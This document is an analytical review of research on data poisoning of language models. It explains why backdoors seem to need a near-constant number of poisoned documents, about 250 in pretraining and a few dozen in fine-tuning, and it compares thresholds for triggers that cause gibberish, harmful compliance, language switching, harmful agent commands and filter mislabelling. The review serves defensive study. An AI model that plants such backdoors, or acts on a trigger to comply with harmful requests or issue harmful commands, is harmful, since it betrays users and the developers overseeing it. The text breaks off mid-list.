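# Why larger models may need no more poisoned examples than smaller ones

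## The puzzle and the three proposed explanations

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model through its training data. Developers of language models collect much of that data from the public web, where anyone can publish pages intended to corrupt a model. Researchers long measured the attacker's task as a percentage of the training data. In experiments since October 2025, a roughly constant number of poisoned documents was enough, even as the models and their training data grew about twentyfold. Researchers have not settled why. Larger models may learn more from each example, models may memorize distinctive rare patterns, or the rest of the data may do little to counteract a behaviour tied to a rare signal.

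### How a language model learns from text

A large language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability approaches 0.

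Training lowers the loss by small adjustments. Calculus gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed a little, and these rates together form the gradient. The training program then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of each step. Each step uses the average gradient over a different batch of text. Pretraining is the long first stage, on a huge and mostly unvetted collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen dataset, usually to turn the model into an assistant. The procedure raises the probability of whatever text comes next in a passage, without checking whether the passage is true or sensible.

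### Poisoned examples, triggers and backdoors

A poisoned example is a training example that someone has inserted or altered to teach a model an unwanted behaviour. All other training data is clean. A trigger is an input feature, such as a rare string of characters, meant to switch the behaviour on. A model has a backdoor if it shows the behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears.

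Ordinary testing easily misses a backdoor, since testers who do not know the trigger have no reason to type it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted a backdoor that made models answer with gibberish when given the trigger. They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. Without the trigger, the output of poisoned and clean models had indistinguishable perplexity. They also poisoned models without a trigger, teaching them to prefer one product over a rival or to get a factual comparison wrong. These attacks are not backdoors, because they change the answer for every user who asks.

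### Why training data grows with the model

Developers with a fixed compute budget must divide it between a bigger model and more training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) used over 400 trained models to find the best division, and concluded that the number of training tokens should double whenever model size doubles. The paper's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. A model with about that ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal.

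The ratio comes from a fitted formula for the loss, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that α and β are nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of D to N nearly constant across compute budgets. If both exponents are 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A, the loss for a given budget is lowest when the two fractions are equal, which gives D/N = 2.85^(1/0.35), or about 20.

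Commercial models are now trained on far more data per parameter than is Chinchilla-optimal. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's LLaMA-3 8B had roughly 1,900 training tokens per parameter, because a smaller model with extra training is cheaper to run. Results from Chinchilla-optimal runs may not apply to such a model, since it has seen much more clean data than a Chinchilla-optimal model of the same size.

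### A percentage or a count

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples a model is trained on. The poison fraction is the share of all training examples (or tokens) that are poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues mostly used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 1 billion tokens in every trillion. A Chinchilla-optimal model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to poison 12 million tokens for the small model and 260 million for the large one. With 1,680 tokens per document, that is about 7,100 documents and 155,000 documents respectively. If attackers must poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, larger models are harder to attack because they train on more data.

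*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor at both of these sizes and at two sizes in between. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 12-billion-token corpus and 0.00016% of the 260-billion-token corpus. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours.

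The earlier results do not contradict this. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so in their runs a given fraction was always the same count. Their gibberish attack clearly worked when at least 0.001% of the tokens, or 1 million, were poisoned. The next lower setting was 100,000 tokens, so the figure of 420,000 falls between the two. The comparison is loose because they measured success after further training that turned the models into assistants.

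One reason to expect the percentage of poisoned data to matter is that training can be thought of as minimizing an average, (1 − ε) × the loss on clean data + ε × the loss on poisoned data, where ε is the poison fraction. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that under certain smoothness conditions, when ε is small, the best parameters move away from their clean values by an amount proportional to ε. If ε falls by a factor of 22, the shift shrinks by the same factor. They studied the general damage that poison does to performance on clean text, which grew with the poison fraction in their pretraining runs. They did not measure backdoors.

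Looking at individual training steps gives a different picture. Souly and colleagues ran some of their smaller experiments on Pythia, a family of open models trained on batches of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens. Suppose both corpora were split into batches of that size, with the 250 poisoned documents spread evenly. About one batch in 23 would contain a poisoned document in the 12-billion-token run, compared with about one in 500 in the 260-billion-token run. A poisoned document would have the same weight within its batch in either run, and each run would include about 250 poisoned steps. The larger run would have more clean steps between them. Dilution is any weakening of a fixed number of poisoned examples that comes from adding clean data. On this view, it happens only to the extent that clean steps undo what the model learned from poisoned ones.

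### Two claims that are easy to run together

Anthropic's summary is that poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents "regardless of model and training data size". That wording covers two separate claims.

- Claim (a): at a fixed model size, adding clean data changes little.
- Claim (b): when model and data grow together, the poison count needed stays flat.

Neither claim implies the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the count needed is proportional to D^p / N^q, where p is the strength of dilution and q is the advantage a larger model gives the attacker. Under claim (a), p is close to zero. Along the Chinchilla-optimal path, D is always 20 × N, so the count varies as N^(p − q), and claim (b) requires only that p and q be about equal. If both were 0.5, claim (b) would be exactly true but claim (a) would be false, because doubling the clean data for one model would raise the count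 by 41%.

If both claims held exactly, q would also have to be zero, and larger models would learn no more from each poisoned example than smaller ones. An explanation based on larger models' learning ability therefore requires at least some dilution. Souly and colleagues recognize this, writing that greater size may make poisoning more effective if added clean data has at least a small dampening effect.

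A small effect of that kind could easily go undetected in the existing evidence. To test claim (a) in pretraining, Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller models on half and double the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, a fourfold range. With p at 0.1, a fourfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only 15%. Over the 22-fold range between the smallest and largest corpora, the increase would be 36%, and a modest advantage from model size could cancel it. In the 161 fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall* (2026), the number of poisoned examples rather than their fraction of the data determined whether a backdoor took hold. Those runs all used one 4-billion-parameter model, so they bear only on claim (a).

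### Three explanations

Sample efficiency is how much a model learns from a given number of examples. On this explanation, dilution does weaken the attack, but larger models learn more from each poisoned example, and the two effects offset each other when model and data grow in step. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) provides earlier evidence that size helps the attacker. With 100 poisoned samples at every size, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified triggered inputs at more than twice the rate of a 770-million-parameter model. The explanation's weakness is that there is no obvious reason for the gain from size to match the loss from dilution across a 22-fold range. If they matched only partly, the number of poisoned examples needed would drift up or down.

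A model memorizes when it retains something that is specific to a few training examples and not implied by the rest of the data. Natural text has a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that each occur only a few times, such as an obscure surname, a discontinued file format, or a village mentioned once in a local newspaper. To predict such text well, a model must learn from very few occurrences, and it may learn a poisoned pattern the same way if the pattern resembles nothing else. In the gibberish experiments, each poisoned document contained different random text, so the model must have memorized the link between the trigger and randomness in general, not whole passages. *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorization in purpose-built models, raises a difficulty for claim (a). It compared 8-billion-parameter models that had the same inserted passages in 100 billion and in 500 billion tokens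 of training text, and found weaker memorization with the larger corpus. Anyone who defends the memorization explanation has to say why a larger corpus would weaken memorization of a trigger less than it weakened memorization of those passages.

According to the non-competition explanation, clean examples never penalize the model for what it does after the trigger, because a well-chosen trigger never occurs in the clean data. Clean steps teach the model to continue ordinary text sensibly, poisoned steps teach it to produce gibberish after one particular string, and a single model can do both. By contrast, if someone poisons a model to prefer one brand of printer, clean text about the same printers trains it against that preference. However, a network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so clean steps might accidentally weaken the response to the trigger. The formal versions of the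 argument therefore depend on how well a network can separate the two behaviors.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives each explanation's prediction, taken alone and in its simplest form. "Count" means the number of poisoned examples needed to produce a working backdoor or, where there is no trigger, the same unwanted behaviour.

| Change to the experiment | Sample efficiency | Memorization | Non-competition |
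|---|---|---|---|
| (i) Add clean data at fixed model size | Count rises | Count rises somewhat, less for very distinctive patterns | Little change |
| (ii) Enlarge the model at fixed data | Count falls | Count falls | Little change |
| (iii) Remove the trigger, so that the poison concerns ordinary inputs | No special effect | Count rises, because the pattern is less distinctive | Count rises with the amount of clean data on the same inputs |
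| (iv) Use a trigger that also occurs in clean text | No special effect | Count rises as the trigger becomes commoner | Count rises with the number of clean examples that contain the trigger |
| (v) Keep training on clean data afterwards | No clear prediction | Backdoor fades | Backdoor persists, apart from accidental erosion |

Adding clean data at fixed model size directly tests claim (a) and tests non-competition against the other two explanations. The simple prediction is "little change", but clean data may even strengthen the poison's effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples that on their own never made it answer in German. When they added 100,000 similar clean examples without the trigger, the model answered in German to 72% of triggered prompts. Removing the trigger from the poisoned examples eliminated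 the effect.

Sample efficiency and memorization both predict that a larger model trained on the same data will need fewer poisoned examples, so finding this effect would not distinguish between the two explanations.

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the trigger is a phrase that also occurs once in every 10 million tokens of clean text. It then occurs 1,200 times in the clean text of the 12-billion-token corpus and 26,000 times in that of the 260-billion-token corpus. With 250 poisoned documents added to each, about one in six passages containing the trigger is poisoned in the smaller corpus and fewer than one in a hundred in the larger. If non-competition is right, the percentage of poisoned passages among those containing the trigger does matter in this case.

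Experiments without a trigger need careful interpretation, because many vary the poison fraction while keeping the corpus the same size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) inserted text that favoured one entity over another. A 65-million-parameter model's preference for the favoured entity rose by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points at poison fractions of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. The number of poisoned examples also rose tenfold at each step, so we cannot tell from these figures alone whether the number or the fraction mattered.

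Continuing to train on clean data tests for forgetting, the loss of a learned behaviour during further training on other data. The prediction for memorization is based on *Hubble*, which found that passages inserted only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memorization by the end.

The three explanations can hold together. A rare trigger makes a pattern distinctive and also keeps clean data from contradicting it, so replacing it with a common phrase changes both. A larger model might both retain rare patterns better and learn faster from each example. Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned examples suffice but did not test the cause or try to separate these explanations. Their introduction cites earlier work on the sample efficiency of larger models as a reason to doubt that attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. From their own data, they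 propose only one mechanism, that a model may need a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned examples, and they leave it as a hypothesis for further work.

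## Experiments that vary poisoned and clean data separately

Experiments can separate the number of poisoned examples from their share of the data by holding the number fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues used such designs in pretraining and fine-tuning, and other researchers have since tried parts of them on other behaviours.

### Seventy-two pretrained models

In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained all four sizes on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. This gave eight combinations of model and corpus size, with corpora ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the corpus. They trained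 each configuration with three random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance, which made 72 models in total.

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger, partly because this behaviour can be measured right after pretraining. A backdoor that makes an assistant comply with harmful requests is harder to measure at that stage, since a model that has not yet learned to refuse will continue a harmful text anyway. They had each model continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, then compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, a level at which the text is noticeably degraded.

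With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The models also acquired the behaviour at similar points in training. When Souly and colleagues plotted the rise against the number of poisoned documents seen so far, the curves for different models lay close together. The curves agreed best in the runs with 500 poisoned documents, where the ranges across seeds overlapped throughout.

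These results quite firmly rule out the idea that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the corpus. For the largest model, trained on 260 billion tokens, 250 poisoned documents were enough. If the required share were constant, that model would have needed more than 2,100, because 100 were too few for the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens.

### Changing the clean data at a fixed model size

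The comparison across all four model sizes tests claim (b), that the count stays flat when model and data grow together. Only the two smaller sizes are used to test claim (a), that extra clean data changes little for a model of a given size. The 600-million-parameter model was trained separately on 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model on 20, 40 and 80 billion. In all six cases, 100 documents failed and 250 worked. These results also rule out a constant percentage, because if 100 documents are too few in 6 billion tokens, more than 400 would be necessary in 24 billion, where 250 worked.

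The same runs are much weaker evidence that dilution is absent. In the illustrative rule D^p / N^q for the count needed, p is the strength of dilution and q is the advantage of a larger model. Outcomes at 100, 250 and 500 documents show only that each model's threshold is between 100 and 250. The threshold could therefore have risen by a factor of almost 2.5 between the half-size and double-size corpora without changing any result. That is a fourfold range of data, so p could be as high as 0.66. For claim (b), the same factor applies over a 22-fold range, so p − q could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3.

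Those are outer limits, and the learning curves probably narrow them. A 600-million-parameter model with 500 poisoned documents in 6 billion tokens has trained on 250 of them after about 3 billion tokens. The same model with 250 poisoned documents in 24 billion tokens reaches the last of them near the end of training, after eight times as much clean text. If the curves for these runs coincide, dilution must be mild. However, the two models are compared at different stages of training. Souly and colleagues also report that the link between count and success became more consistent as models grew, so the curves are less consistent for the small models, which are the only ones that test claim (a).

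The uncertainty matters most for models trained far past the Chinchilla-optimal point. The highest ratio in these experiments was 40 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 1,900 for Meta's LLaMA-3 8B. Going from 20 tokens per parameter to 1,900 multiplies the data by 95. The attacker would then need 58% more poisoned documents if p were 0.1, and 20 times as many if p were 0.66. A 20-fold increase is far smaller than the 95-fold increase in data, but it is hardly "near-constant".

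### Language switching in Pythia

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish only requires its output to break down, so results about it might not apply to other backdoors. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, which leaves the output coherent. To avoid full pretraining runs, they started from a published copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model saved halfway through its training, after 71,000 batches. They trained it for 300 more steps with between 0.1% and 5% of the examples poisoned.

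All of these runs had the same length, so those with a higher fraction of poisoned data had also seen more poisoned examples by the end of training. Souly and colleagues therefore compared the runs midway, at points when they had seen equal numbers of poisoned examples. With 1,024 passages per batch and 5% of them poisoned, the 300th poisoned passage arrives after about 6 steps. At 0.1%, it arrives after about 293 steps, by which time the model has seen about fifty times as much clean text. The runs had similar attack success rates at equal counts, although models needed slightly more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch.

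The fiftyfold range is wider than the fourfold range in the first experiment, but it was tested over only 300 steps. Those steps contain about 630 million tokens in total, and the model had already trained on 149 billion. The runs therefore show that clean text between poisoned examples has little effect over a short stretch of training, but they don't show what happens over a whole pretraining run.

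A companion experiment varied the amount of clean text that came before the poison. Souly and colleagues took copies of Pythia after about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens of training and trained each on ten batches of entirely poisoned passages, using the same learning rate. Each copy had a high attack success rate after four batches, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect. However, they measured success only every 1,024 passages, so they would have missed a difference of a few hundred.

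### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes little compute, so experiments can vary the amount of clean data much more. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when the trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, made one pass through each dataset, and took the median of five runs at every setting. The attack's success again depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The models mostly kept refusing when the trigger was absent or replaced with a similar-looking string.

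For every harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger and a refusal. The rest was harmless instruction data. A dataset of 1,000 examples with 30 poisoned ones thus has 30 refusals and 940 harmless examples. With the same poison, a dataset of 100,000 still has 30 refusals, but 99,940 harmless examples. The experiment therefore added only clean data that had little to do with harmful requests, while the number of refusals, the clean examples most similar to the poison, stayed the same. This is good evidence that unrelated material does not dilute a backdoor, but the experiment did not test what a hundredfold increase in refusals would do.

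Their experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune through a commercial service, comes closer to testing that. The planted behaviour was again a switch to German. The clean data were ordinary questions with English answers, and the poisoned examples were questions of the same kind with the trigger added and German answers. Here the clean examples differed from the poisoned ones mainly in lacking the trigger, and their number did grow a hundredfold, across datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

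If the smallest dataset needed 50 poisoned examples and the largest needed 90, p would be about 0.13. This is a far tighter limit than the pretraining runs give, but most settings had only two runs, and most settings with 100,000 examples had only one.

Souly and colleagues also planted the harmful-compliance backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. The researchers could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

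### What the fitted formulas imply

Souly and colleagues summarized these results with formulas that give the attack success rate from the dataset size n and the poison count β. For Llama, the formula is

success = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

The inner term 0.86^β is 1 with no poison and shrinks by 14% with every poisoned example. When it is close to 1, success is about 0.86/n, or practically zero. As the term approaches zero, n raised to that power approaches 1, and success levels off at 86%.

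To find the count that gives 80% success, set the left side to 0.80 and divide by 0.86, which gives 0.930. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

0.86^β × ln n = 0.0723

For n = 1,000, ln n is 6.91, so 0.86^β must equal 0.0105, and β is about 30. For n = 100,000, ln n is 11.51, so 0.86^β must equal 0.0063, and β is about 34. The attacker needs three or four more poisoned examples when the data increases a hundredfold.

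The increase is so small because the formula depends on dataset size only through the logarithm of a logarithm. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln n by 5/3, and to compensate the attacker must add ln(5/3) / 0.151, or 3.4, poisoned examples, whatever the target success rate. At 50% success, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples for the smaller dataset and 20 for the larger. In a power law over this range, the exponent p would be about 0.02 at 80% success and 0.04 at 50%.

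The exact numbers are approximate. The published coefficients are rounded to two digits, which alone would allow anything from 29 to 32 examples at n = 1,000. Souly and colleagues found the form of the equation by symbolic regression, a computer search through many possible formulas, rather than deriving it from a theory of learning. The formulas were built from addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms. They kept the simplest one that fitted well, and their stated rule favoured formulas containing the dataset size, so the presence of n in the Llama formula is not in itself evidence of dilution. They also caution that a different range of data or set of permitted operations could produce a different equation.

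The formula for language switching in GPT-3.5 shows how misleading the rounded version can be. It is

success = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

For 80% success, the fit gives about 32 poisoned examples at n = 1,000 and 37 at n = 100,000, whereas the experiments required 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues report an average error of 0.008 for this fit, which is hard to reconcile with such a gap. Rounding is a likely reason. A printed 0.9 could stand for any number between 0.85 and 0.95, and a value of 0.94 would give 54 and 63 examples, inside the observed range. This correction changes the predicted counts, but they still grow slowly with n.

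The fitted formula for Pythia, success = 0.0047^(0.37^β), does not include n. It reaches 80% at a β of about 3.2. Here β apparently counts fully poisoned batches of 1,024 passages each. It cannot count single passages, because the copies of Pythia needed about four such batches. Its values are therefore not comparable with those in the two fine-tuning formulas.

### A much higher threshold for an agent

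*SilentCall* is the closest replication of the fine-tuning result, and it tests a behaviour that Souly and colleagues left for future work. The model was an agent, meaning a language model that acts by issuing commands to other software, and the backdoor made it issue a harmful command alongside the legitimate one. It was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's own unchanged. Across 161 runs, the number of poisoned examples ranged from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. A backdoor counted as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

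No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples passed that mark, even where 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common with about 1,000 or more. Chance strongly affected results near the boundary. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their seed and ended with almost identical training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The sweep shows that a high poison fraction is not enough for the attack to succeed, but its evidence that a low fraction does not hinder the attack is weaker than the paper suggests. *SilentCall* reports no steady trend when the runs are grouped by fraction, citing a drop from 22 successes in 48 runs with 25% to 35% of the data poisoned to 6 in 17 runs with 35% to 45%. Over the full range, however, success tends to rise with the poison fraction. None of the 18 runs below 15% succeeded and most of the 29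 runs between 15% and 25% failed, while 21 of the 24 runs above 55% succeeded.

The effects of poison count and poison fraction are hard to separate because the clean data varied only fourfold. With at most 3,181 clean examples, a run can have a poison fraction below 15% only if it has fewer than about 560 poisoned examples, which is under the 750 floor. The sweep therefore has no run with, for example, 1,000 poisoned examples making up 1% of the data. A bigger clean corpus may well offer no protection against this behaviour, but the evidence for that claim across a wide range of corpus sizes still comes from Souly and colleagues.

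The clean examples also affected how often the model misbehaved without the trigger. Of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 produced a model that misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests. Of the 27 successful runs with more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 did. In the successful runs with just 795 clean examples, the median model issued the harmful command on 94% of ordinary requests. Such a model has learned the unwanted behaviour but does not have a backdoor, because the trigger makes little difference to what it does. The clean examples came from the same pool of conversations as the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger and the harmful command, so training on them teaches the model not to issue the command when the trigger is absent.

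### Adapters that need about twenty examples

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports a very different threshold. Lelle used LoRA to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model as a security filter that labels incoming prompts as malicious or benign. The backdoor made it label malicious prompts as benign when they contained the trigger. The attack success rate was 2% with 10 poisoned examples. Averaged over three seeds, it was 31% with 15 examples, 73% with 20 and 92% with 23. A run with 25 reached 100%.

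All of these runs used the same 546 clean examples, so the poisoned fraction rose with the count, from 2.7% of the data at 15 poisoned examples to 4.0% at 23. The study finds a threshold for one setting but cannot show whether the count or the fraction produced it.

A count of poisoned examples can also mean either the number of distinct examples or the number of times the model trains on them. Lelle trained for a fixed 200 steps of 16 examples, enough for five or six passes through the data, so the model trained on 20 distinct poisoned examples more than a hundred times in total. Had he doubled the clean data and kept the 200 steps, the model would have trained on each poisoned example about half as often. Souly and colleagues instead trained for longer as they added data, which kept the total constant. Their finding therefore applies to developers who train on everything they collect, but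 does not carry over to those who sample a fixed amount from a growing pool.

Small changes to the setup moved Lelle's threshold. With 25 poisoned examples, adapters with half the capacity averaged only a 53% success rate, and a longer trigger made of common words reached 79%, compared with 100% for the original trigger. A 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

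### When more clean data strengthens the poison

All of the results so far are compatible with weak or no dilution. Clarke and colleagues found the opposite of dilution in the experiment where a model learned to answer in German only after they added clean examples to the poisoned ones. The extra training does not explain this, because the model still never answered in German when they trained it on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture required. Using twenty times as many poisoned examples without clean data produced at most 4% German answers.

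They also held the total at 30,000 examples and varied the poison fraction. With no poison, triggered prompts never produced German. The rate rose to 59% when 30% of the data was poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was. The attack failed at the highest poison count and fraction, so neither predicts success by itself in that experiment.

Unlike those in the earlier studies, the poisoned examples in this work did not show the behaviour directly. They were lists of numbers written by a model told to speak German, and they contained no German. A second experiment used outdated names of American birds, which led models to answer unrelated questions in a 19th-century style. With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of triggered answers were in that style. After Clarke and colleagues added 20,000 clean examples with bird names still in use, the figure rose to 72% for one model and 77% for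 another. In these cases the model has to learn what the poisoned examples have in common and whether the trigger is related to it, and clean examples of the same task provide a contrast. The task was easier for GPT-3.5 because each poisoned example paired the trigger with a German answer.

Even here, the effect requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned bird names instead of 600, and the same total amount of data, the second model's rate was only 8%. The kind of clean data also matters. Similar clean data strengthened the effect, but unrelated instruction data weakened it, so "adding clean data" can mean different experiments. The additional data in the Llama runs was unrelated to the poison and made almost no difference, while in *SilentCall* it closely matched the poison and kept the behaviour tied to its trigger.

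### How widely the count differs between settings

In each setting where researchers varied the amount of clean data and the poisoned examples openly showed the target behaviour, the number of poisoned examples predicted the attack's success better than their fraction of the training data did. The number needed differs from one setting to another.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Range of data at fixed model size | Poisoned examples needed |
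|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | Fourfold, two smaller models only | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama fine-tuning | Compliance with harmful requests | Hundredfold | About 30 to 34 for 80% success (fitted) |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 fine-tuning | Answers in German | Hundredfold | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
| *SilentCall* | Harmful command by an agent | Fourfold (clean examples) | At least 750 for 90% success |
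| Lelle | Wrong label from a filter | None | About 23 for 90% success |

The highest threshold in the table is more than thirty times the lowest. The spread comes partly from differences in the standard of success, the number of passes through the data, and the training method. Changing the learning rate alone shifted the GPT-3.5 threshold several-fold. The planted behaviour and the model probably matter too. *ToxScreen* (2026) planted several kinds of backdoor in models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent pattern. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly at 1 and 4 billion parameters but at most 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, which was the most susceptible model to a backdoor against refusals. Defenders therefore have no basis for assuming that the 250 documents that sufficed for gibberish are the right number for any other behaviour.

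Evidence from pretraining is especially lacking for complex behaviours. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during pretraining that made a later agent run an attacker's command, and the backdoor grew stronger with model size. Their main results used 100 million poisoned tokens out of 100 billion (0.1%), about 240 times as much poison as the gibberish backdoor required. That ratio overstates the difference in difficulty, because they did not set out to find the minimum and their backdoor also had to survive further training. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so lowering the poison fraction also lowered the poison count, and the effects of the two cannot be separated. The pretraining runs of Halder and colleagues have the same problem, because the poisoned and clean models trained on equal numbers of tokens. The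 damage to ordinary text in those runs followed a power law in the poison fraction, but at any one training length it would follow the same power law in the count.

The controlled pretraining results also stop at 13 billion parameters. GPT-3.5-Turbo may be larger, but OpenAI has not disclosed its size. The model had also learned German and could answer harmful questions before the fine-tuning experiments, so the poison only had to connect an existing ability to the trigger, whereas a model in pretraining learns its abilities and the backdoor together.

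The runs in which model and data grew together fit all three explanations. The fixed-size runs are more informative, and they are some evidence against sample efficiency as the main cause. If dilution in pretraining were as weak as the Llama formula implies, with p at 0.02 to 0.04, a 22-fold larger corpus would raise the number of poisoned examples needed by only 7% to 13%, so larger models would have almost no dilution to compensate for. However, the extra data in the Llama runs was unrelated to the poison, and the pretraining grid is too coarse to rule out much more dilution.

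Non-competition predicts weak dilution. Memorization also predicts it when the pattern is sufficiently distinctive, and the triggers that Souly and colleagues used were both absent from the clean data and unlike ordinary text. *SilentCall* is an exception, because its trigger was an ordinary calendar year that happened to be missing from the clean examples. It also has the highest threshold in the table. Memorization could explain this, since a date is less distinctive than a nonsense phrase, but the planted behaviour was also more complicated, and either difference could account for the result. Runs that change only the trigger are needed to tell the two explanations apart.

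## Comparisons across model sizes and the case for sample efficiency

Sample efficiency can offset dilution only if larger models need fewer poisoned examples than smaller ones trained on the same data. Most studies that compare sizes this way have found larger models easier to poison. But larger models reproduce more training text verbatim, so memorization could also explain this result. A larger model can also score higher on a test of harmful behaviour without having learned more from each example.

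### Where the claim comes from

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that larger ones reach a given loss after fewer training steps and fewer tokens. They concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to make models bigger. The Chinchilla work later revised that advice, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still reports the sample-efficiency finding as a separate observation.

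The finding concerns the average loss on ordinary text. When data is plentiful, Kaplan and colleagues describe the loss of a model with N parameters after S steps as

L = (N₀/N)^0.076 + (S₀/S)^0.76

where N₀ is about 8.8 × 10^13 and S₀ is about 2,100. The first term is a floor that the model cannot get below however long it trains, and larger models have a lower floor. The second term shrinks with training and does not depend on N. By this formula, a 600-million-parameter model has a floor of about 2.5 and a 13-billion-parameter model (well beyond the sizes they trained) has one of about 2.0. The smaller model needs about three times as many steps as the larger one to reach a loss of 2.8 and about eight times as many to reach 2.6, and it never reaches 2.4. The larger model gets there sooner because its floor is lower, although each step removes the same amount of loss from both.

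In the standard Chinchilla formula, too, only one term depends on the amount of data, so an extra token lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. But Kaplan and colleagues' standard formula for limited data adds the size and data terms before raising the sum to a power, so an extra token lowers the loss more for a larger model. At 12 billion tokens, one more token would lower the loss of a 13-billion-parameter model nearly three times as much as that of a 600-million-parameter model.

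Neither formula was meant to describe how quickly a model learns one rare association. A backdoor planted by 250 documents has almost no effect on the average loss over billions of tokens, so measuring that average cannot show how model size affects the backdoor.

Halder and colleagues fitted a power law to the damage poison does to ordinary text, and both its slope and its intercept increased with model size. A steeper slope means the damage falls off faster as the poison becomes rarer. Larger models could therefore be more sensitive at high poison fractions and less sensitive at the tiny ones that matter for pretraining attacks. The fitted values also changed as a single 774-million-parameter model trained, so they do not depend on size alone.

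### Fine-tuning models of different sizes on the same data

The early evidence from fine-tuning was mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, larger models misclassified more triggered inputs and reached the same error rate in fewer training iterations. In a second experiment, where the poison trained the models to produce random text or repeat the trigger, the 770-million- and 3-billion-parameter models behaved similarly, and the 11-billion-parameter model was less susceptible.

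Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, for five passes through the data, using a memory-saving form of LoRA. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned. At any given rate, all the models therefore trained on the same number of poisoned examples, up to 100.

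Bowen and colleagues tested three behaviours:

- answering harmful requests, with passages from books as the clean data
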